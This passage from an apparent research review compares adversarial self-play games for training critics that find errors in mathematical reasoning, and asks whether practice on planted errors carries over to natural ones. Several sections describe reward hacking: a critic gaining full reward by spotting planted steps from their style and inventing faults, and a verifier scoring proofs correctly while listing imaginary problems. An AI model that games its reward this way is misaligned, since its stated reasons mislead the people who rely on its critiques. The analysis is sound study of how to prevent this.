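| Game with self-written repairs | 98.7 | 95.1 | 85.7 | 72.7 |
| Frozen polluter, self-written repairs | – | – | 40.2 | 33.0 |
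| GPT-5 as polluter, self-written repairs | – | – | 83.0 | 68.5 |

The game alone accounted for 29.7 points of the 84.0-point gain in recovery on solved problems, or about a third. It accounted for 8.7 points of the 76.9-point gain in finding and explaining errors, or about a ninth. By this measure, most of the improvement came from imitating repairs, which isn't adversarial.

But the two parts also depend on each other. With self-written repairs in place, training the polluter instead of freezing it raised recovery on all problems from 40.2% to 85.7%. This result favors a trained polluter over a frozen one, and SPC has no comparable control. However, GPT-5 did nearly as well in the polluter's role without any training against the solver. The solver seems to need errors that are hard to recover from, whether or not the model that writes them adapts to the solver.

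The scores on all problems are hard to trust because the ratios between them are too regular. For all four models that Li and colleagues trained, the recovery and MR-GSM8K scores with GPT-5's repairs are 1.35 times those from the game alone, to the published decimal place. The scores with a frozen polluter are always between 1.15 and 1.18 times those from the game alone. On solved problems, the ratio for GPT-5's repairs is always between 1.51 and 1.54. Different models and tests are unlikely to produce such constant ratios, especially when repeated training runs differ by a point or more. Until someone explains the pattern, the comparison with the frozen polluter is weak evidence.

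The starting scores are also surprisingly low. Qwen3-8B solved only 84.9% of ordinary GSM8K problems before training, although the larger Qwen3-14B gets nearly all of the harder MATH500 problems right. Li and colleagues limited solutions to 1,024 tokens in training, which is short for a reasoning model. If the tests had the same limit, some of the gain may come from learning to finish within it.

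### A solver that isn't trying to deceive

*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains a solver together with a smaller judge. No model plants errors, so the judge sees only the solver's natural ones. A program cuts each solution into slices of about 320 tokens, and the judge accepts or rejects each slice. The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, plus the fraction of its slices that the judge accepts.

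Accepted slices earn reward even when the answer is wrong, so the solver can still gain from a persuasive error. But the reward doesn't favor an error over a correct step that the judge would also accept.

The judge's reward has two parts. The first rewards it for telling the solver's slices apart from reference slices by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The second, which has half the weight, rewards it for passing slices from solutions with right final answers and failing slices from the others. Neither part measures whether a slice is correct. The first rewards the judge for rejecting the solver's slices even when they contain no error, and the second treats every slice of a solution with a wrong answer as bad.

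The solver improved all the same. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a 1.5B judge.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Reward for final answers only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| With a fixed judge | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| With a judge that trains alongside | 61.3 | 44.3 |

The fixed judge had already been trained on about a tenth of the training problems, with verdicts from OpenAI's o4-mini. Training it alongside the solver added another 2.7 and 2.3 points. Averaging each score over 30 runs removes most of the sampling noise, but each test has only 30 problems, so the gains could differ on other problems.

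Some of the benefit may come from imitating DeepSeek-R1 rather than from avoiding errors. On AIME 2024, a judge trained only to recognise the reference slices raised the score to 60.2, compared with 59.4 for one trained only to agree with final answers. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues used Gemini's reasoning as the reference. Human experts could tell the solver's slices from Gemini's 82.3% of the time before training and 55.9% afterwards, which is close to chance. The team doesn't report how often the judge's verdicts agree with human step labels, so the judge's value as a step critic is unknown.

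### A critic that may mislead

The Critic-Discernment Game, from *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, gives the deceptive role to a critic. After the solver writes a solution, a helpful critic points out an error if the answer is wrong, or a misleading critic invents one if it is right. The solver must decide whether to revise without knowing which critic it has. Both critics are told in the same prompt that the solution is wrong, so their style shouldn't reveal which one is misleading.

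The helpful critic wins if the solver's revision is right, and the misleading critic wins if the solver abandons a right answer. The solver wins if it ends with a right answer, and gets a higher reward if its first answer was also right. All three models then learn by imitating their own successful outputs. As in SPC, each round of training restarts from the initial models and merges the data from both rounds.

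Unlike SPC's generator, which trains the critic to catch errors, the misleading critic trains the solver to resist false alarms. The final answer again determines whether an objection counts as valid or as a false alarm. If a solution reaches the right answer through a false step, the misleading critic may point to that step, and the solver then learns to dismiss a valid objection.

The trained solver, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also got better at judging single steps. Its accuracy rose from 64.4% to 69.3% on GSM8K and from 55.4% to 67.5% on MATH500. The test used natural errors on problems that the original model usually solved, and GPT-4o marked the first wrong step. Half of the tested steps were correct.

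A further comparison, measured in F1, shows how much of this came from the misleading critic.

| Training | F1, GSM8K | F1, MATH500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.0 | 64.4 |
| Imitating the model's own right answers, no game | 75.4 | 67.4 |
| Game without the misleading critic | 76.2 | 68.9 |
| Game without the helpful critic | 76.2 | 69.7 |
| Full game | 76.9 | 71.4 |

Training without any game accounts for 3.0 of the 7.0 points gained on MATH500. Adding the misleading critic to a game that already has the helpful one contributes 2.5 points on MATH500 and only 0.7 on GSM8K. With 200 correct and 200 wrong steps in the test, both differences could be due to chance.

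### The four designs side by side

The judge in this table is the model that decides whether something is wrong. In GASP and the Critic-Discernment Game, the solver plays this role.

| Design | What contains the planted error | Test of wrongness | What the judge sees | Who earns reward for what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hide and Seek Game | A whole solution | The final answer differs from the reference | The solution and the reference answer | Generator: a wrong answer, and more if the diagnosis or correction fails. Diagnoser: a right verdict, and more if the correction succeeds |
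| GASP | About 10% of the solver's own correct solution | The solver fails when it continues | The problem and the solution up to the end of the rewritten part | Polluter: the solver's failure. Solver: a right final answer |
| Generative Adversarial Reasoner | Nothing, since all errors are natural | None for single slices; a wrong final answer counts against all of them | One slice of a solution | Solver: a right final answer and accepted slices. Judge: recognising reference slices, and verdicts that agree with the final answer |
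| Critic-Discernment Game | A critique of a correct solution | The solution's final answer was right, so the criticism counts as false | The problem, its own solution and the critique | Misleading critic: a right answer abandoned. Helpful critic: a wrong answer corrected. Solver: a right answer at the end, and more if it was right from the start |

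## Whether practice on planted errors carries over to real ones

A sneaky generator produces wrong steps by design, but in actual use the critic has to catch unintended errors in a solver's work. Practice on planted errors could fail to prepare the critic for this in two ways.

The critic may learn to recognise rewritten steps instead of wrong ones. APRM's judge faces this risk. SPC's critic does too, because one 7B generator writes all the planted errors and three other models write the correct steps. The game gives some protection, because the generator is rewarded when the critic accepts its step, so training should remove patterns that identify its steps. Chen and colleagues don't report testing the critic on reworded correct steps, which would show whether it relies on style.

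What the generator has learned also limits the errors it can plant. A 7B model can easily miscount divisors, but it is unlikely to misuse a theorem it has barely learned, and training against a critic with the same knowledge won't lead it to make such errors.

### SPC's record on natural errors

The best evidence for transfer is that SPC's critic improved on real errors labelled by people. However, it did not consistently catch more of them. Over two rounds, its recall on wrong steps rose by 2.7 points on PRM800K, only slightly more than sampling error would explain, and fell by 11.2 points on DeltaBench.

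These figures include rejections that were right by luck. Let f be the share of correct steps that the critic rejects, each time because of a fault that isn't there. Suppose it invents faults just as often in wrong steps whose real error it misses. If it sees the real error in a share r of wrong steps, its recall on wrong steps is

e = r + (1 − r)f, so r = (e − f) / (1 − f).

By this estimate, self-play raised r from 62% to 69% on PRM800K and from 22% to 31% on DeltaBench. If that is right, the critic got better at spotting natural errors on both tests, and its recall on DeltaBench fell only because it made fewer lucky rejections. The assumption is strong, and testing it would require reading the critiques. The estimate also can't show that the planted errors caused the improvement, since the critic practised on correct steps too.

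### A direct comparison on small tasks

The closest experiment suggests that practice on planted errors does not carry over to real ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to notice errors in their own work on four-digit multiplication and small sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training solutions, a program replaced one to four correct steps with wrong ones. The words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step followed each wrong step, and the models learned to write both.

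The team then cut solutions off just after the first error and checked whether the model flagged it. The program had planted some of these errors, and the others were natural errors made by a model trained only on correct solutions. On multiplication, the Gemma model flagged 83% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones. The Qwen model flagged 100% of the planted errors and 78% of the natural ones, but it corrected 99% of the planted errors and only 40% of the natural ones. On sudoku, Qwen flagged 94% of the planted errors and 8% of the natural ones.

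For multiplication, Wu and colleagues took 100 natural errors from each model and had the program generate 10,000 wrong versions of each step. The exact natural error appeared among them in 95% to 99% of cases, so the drop on multiplication didn't happen because the program planted the wrong errors. They didn't repeat this check for sudoku, where a difference in the kinds of error may explain part of the larger drop.

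A likely explanation is that a planted error usually falls where the model would have calculated correctly, so the step looks wrong to it, whereas a natural error falls where the model's own calculation goes wrong, so it repeats the mistake when checking the step. In line with this, models that noticed a natural error often wrote the same wrong step as the correction.

This problem should affect SPC less. Its generator first learned from natural errors and is rewarded for errors the critic misses, and the completion test keeps only errors that a solver fails to repair. Its critic is also trained with reinforcement learning and judges other models' work, whereas Wu and colleagues used only imitation and tested self-correction. But the critic started from the same model as one of SPC's solvers, so it may miss some of the same errors as that solver.

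No published experiment seems to compare two step critics trained identically except that one saw planted errors and the other natural ones. PRM800K would make this easy, because many of its correct steps come with a natural wrong step from the same point, and a generator could plant another wrong step there. For testing rather than training, the nearest comparison comes from data pipelines. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that three models ranked in the same order on injected faults as on real ones, although the kinds of fault were entirely different. That supports using planted errors to compare critics, but it doesn't show that training on them helps a critic find real errors.

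### Hard2Verify

A demanding test of transfer needs real errors by strong solvers. Hard2Verify contains 200 solutions written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for a proof. Pandit and colleagues had experts judge all 1,860 steps, and 780 were wrong. A step counts as wrong if it relies on a claim without sufficient justification, even if the claim is true.

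As of October 2025, GPT-5 had the highest average recall on single steps in Hard2Verify, 86.5%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that both of SPC's players start from, scored 48.8%, slightly below chance. Weak judges accepted almost every step. The two averages published for the Qwen model imply that it accepted about 84% of the correct steps and caught only about 13% of the wrong ones. In SPC's tests, the same model rejected most correct steps, so its leniency seems to depend heavily on how the question is asked. SPC's critic has no published score on Hard2Verify.

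In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at a single point and then treated it as an identity between polynomials. An open 36B judge accepted the step. SPC's generator would get little reward for planting such a gap, because a solver can often continue from an unjustified claim to the right answer. APRM's judge had a similar weakness with theorems applied where their conditions didn't hold.

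### Natural errors labelled by Lean

In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) labeled steps in proofs without using people, final answers or a sneaky generator. Claude models tried to prove about 17,800 theorems, writing each step both in ordinary language and in the formal language of Lean. The models got no feedback from Lean while writing, so their mistakes stayed in the proofs. Lean then checked the formal version, and the first step that failed showed where to look for the mistake in the ordinary-language version.

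A formal step can fail because of its syntax even when the mathematics is right. A second model therefore read each error message, tried once to repair any faulty syntax, and judged whether the mathematics was wrong. Steps before the first mathematical error counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as wrong. This produced 152,005 labelled steps in 10,634 proofs, 4,264 of which contained an error.

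The labels for wrong steps are noisy. In a blind audit, Claude Opus 5 found no error in 20 of 47 proofs labelled as flawed. The team then removed the proofs whose failures came mainly from the formal code. But in each of the two largest error classes they kept, the auditor had judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B as verifiers, one on these proofs and one on PRM800K, using the same method and number of updates. For a flawed proof, most of the reward depends on recall on correct steps multiplied by recall on wrong steps, so a verifier that gives every step the same verdict usually gets no reward from this part.

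The table shows the results alongside those of some commercial models. IMO-GradingBench contains about 1,000 human-graded proofs for 30 olympiad-level problems. Of the four tests, only PRMBench has planted errors, which a language model inserted into correct solutions. The Hard2Verify scores are for whole solutions, not single steps.

| Judge | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
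| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 37.1 | 53.8 | 74.3 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | 63.1 | 57.0 | 83.0 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on LeanPRM | 72.8 | 66.4 | 74.9 | 47.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1 | 80.7 | 84.9 | 48.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 84.5 | 47.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0 | 85.4 | 84.7 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 83.2 | 79.8 | 47.1 |

The LeanPRM verifier leads the PRM800K verifier by 9.7 points on Hard2Verify. With 200 solutions, each score has a standard error of over three points, so the lead is probably real, but some of it may come from formatting. An answer that a program can't read counts as wrong, which would explain why the untrained model scored below 50%. With their own prompt, Pandit and colleagues got 77.6% from an untrained Qwen3-8B, more than either trained 4B model scored here. GPT-5 reached 89.7% in the same 2025 test.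 Because the prompts differed, these higher scores aren't evidence that newer models are worse judges.

The verifiers also had to pick a correct proof from 16 attempts at each IMO-GradingBench problem. The PRM800K verifier succeeded 33.2% of the time and the LeanPRM verifier 35.9%, little better than the 32.4% for a random choice. The PRM800K verifier accepted about 79% of all the proofs, though only about 30% were correct. Together with its score in the table, this implies that it rejected only about a quarter of the flawed ones.

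### What this means for games that start from PRM800K

The comparison between the two verifiers shows how much the source of natural errors can matter, but it doesn't test training on planted errors, because both verifiers learned from natural ones. On ProcessBench, the PRM800K verifier scored above GPT-5.6 Sol and within two points of the Claude models, but on Hard2Verify it scored 18 to 23 points below all four. ProcessBench mostly contains short solutions like those in PRM800K, so SPC's gain of 6.9 points on ProcessBench is weak evidence that its critic would do better on proofs.

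The same limitation probably affects SPC's generator, which was initially trained on mistakes from one 2023 solver's work on problems with short answers. Each round of SPC restarts from the initial models and penalises large departures from them, which makes it harder for self-play to move beyond that starting point. A team building a critic for proofs would do better to train the initial generator and critic on errors in proofs. The LeanPRM comparison doesn't show whether better labels or more suitable problems made the difference, but such a team could use both.

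The PRMBench scores are another reason for caution about planted errors. Training on PRM800K's natural errors raised the score on ProcessBench by 8.7 points but on PRMBench by only 0.8. The LeanPRM verifier matched GPT-5.6 Sol on PRMBench but was 17 points behind it on IMO-GradingBench. Evidently, a model's skill at finding planted errors doesn't always match its skill at finding natural ones. However, these very different models all scored between 47% and 49% on PRMBench, which suggests that something else, perhaps disputable labels, limits the scores on it.

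Replacing the completion test with Lean would let the game include proofs, but a step that fails in Lean isn't necessarily false. Over a third of the flawed proofs in the unfiltered LeanPRM data failed in ways that had more to do with the formal code than with the mathematics, even though the models that wrote them were trying to succeed. A generator rewarded for each failure could learn to write bad code. A safer rule would require Lean to prove that the rewritten step is false, although this would exclude steps that are true but unjustified.

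### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

SPC's reward doesn't depend on the critic's reasons. This matters for transfer because a critic can earn full reward by recognizing planted steps from their style and then making up a fault. By the estimate above, the round-2 critic made up the fault in about 10% of its correct rejections on PRM800K and about 42% on DeltaBench.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* describes how a team at DeepSeek dealt with this in a verifier for whole proofs. Experts first scored model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier lists the problems it finds and then gives a score of its own. If s is the expert's score and s′ the verifier's, a correctly formatted response at first earned

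1 − |s′ − s|.

A verifier that gave a flawed proof the right score could therefore earn the full reward even if every problem it listed was imaginary. The team had experts grade the verifier's critiques and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades. The reward became

(1 − |s′ − s|) × m,

where m is the meta-verifier's grade for the critique. A right score with worthless criticism now earns 0. The average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied both the grades in training and those used to measure the improvement, so part of the rise may reflect its preferences rather than better criticism.

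DeepSeek needed experts to grade critiques of natural errors because nobody knows in advance why those steps are wrong. Critiques of planted errors could be checked against the generator's plan instead.

DeepSeek's system also gets harder practice without planted errors. The verifier's scores train a prover, and as the prover improves, the mistakes left in its proofs become harder to find. To label new proofs, the team had the verifier examine each one several times and the meta-verifier check the problems it reported. The team gave a low score to proofs with confirmed problems and a 1 to those in which no check confirmed a problem. It discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

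The resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, with extensive search and checking. *DeepSeekMath-V2* shows that a verifier can keep getting harder material from a model trained to produce correct solutions. The paper includes no version trained on planted errors, so it can't show which method gives better practice.

### The distance to research-level proofs

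In the published step-level games and their variants, the models have about 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and work mostly on school and competition problems. Current models write research papers, and the largest example is the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, examines how far formal proofs cover those papers.

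About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, which leaves around 400 without any. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. When the Lean code is missing or leaves out the main theorem, readers still depend on people or language models to check the argument. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that a sneaky generator can plant. Practice on simple planted errors could therefore be useful even for research papers like these, if a critic could follow the surrounding mathematics.

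General-purpose models already catch many natural errors in proofs without such training. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on Hard2Verify and counted a step as wrong if any run rejected it. The model caught around 90% of the wrong steps this way, though the rule also increases false alarms. They then tested the model on 100 research papers containing 109 errors that the papers' authors had later corrected. It found clearly more of these errors when it first divided each proof into small parts with explicit assumptions and checked each part separately.

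Errors in unfamiliar mathematics are harder to catch. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested judges on 21 research-level proofs that experts had already assessed. A judge that read each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10 invalid ones. The two it accepted made false claims about mathematics the model didn't know well and presented them in a rigorous-looking form. An agent that had to spell out every step and justify each outside result rejected all 10 invalid proofs, but it also failed to verify three valid ones. In one, it did not accept without proof that a certain group was linear, which specialists take for granted.

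A generator with the same knowledge gaps as the critic would struggle to plant such false claims deliberately. If it wrote one by accident, SPC would still need a final answer to show that the step was wrong, and most research-level theorems don't have one.
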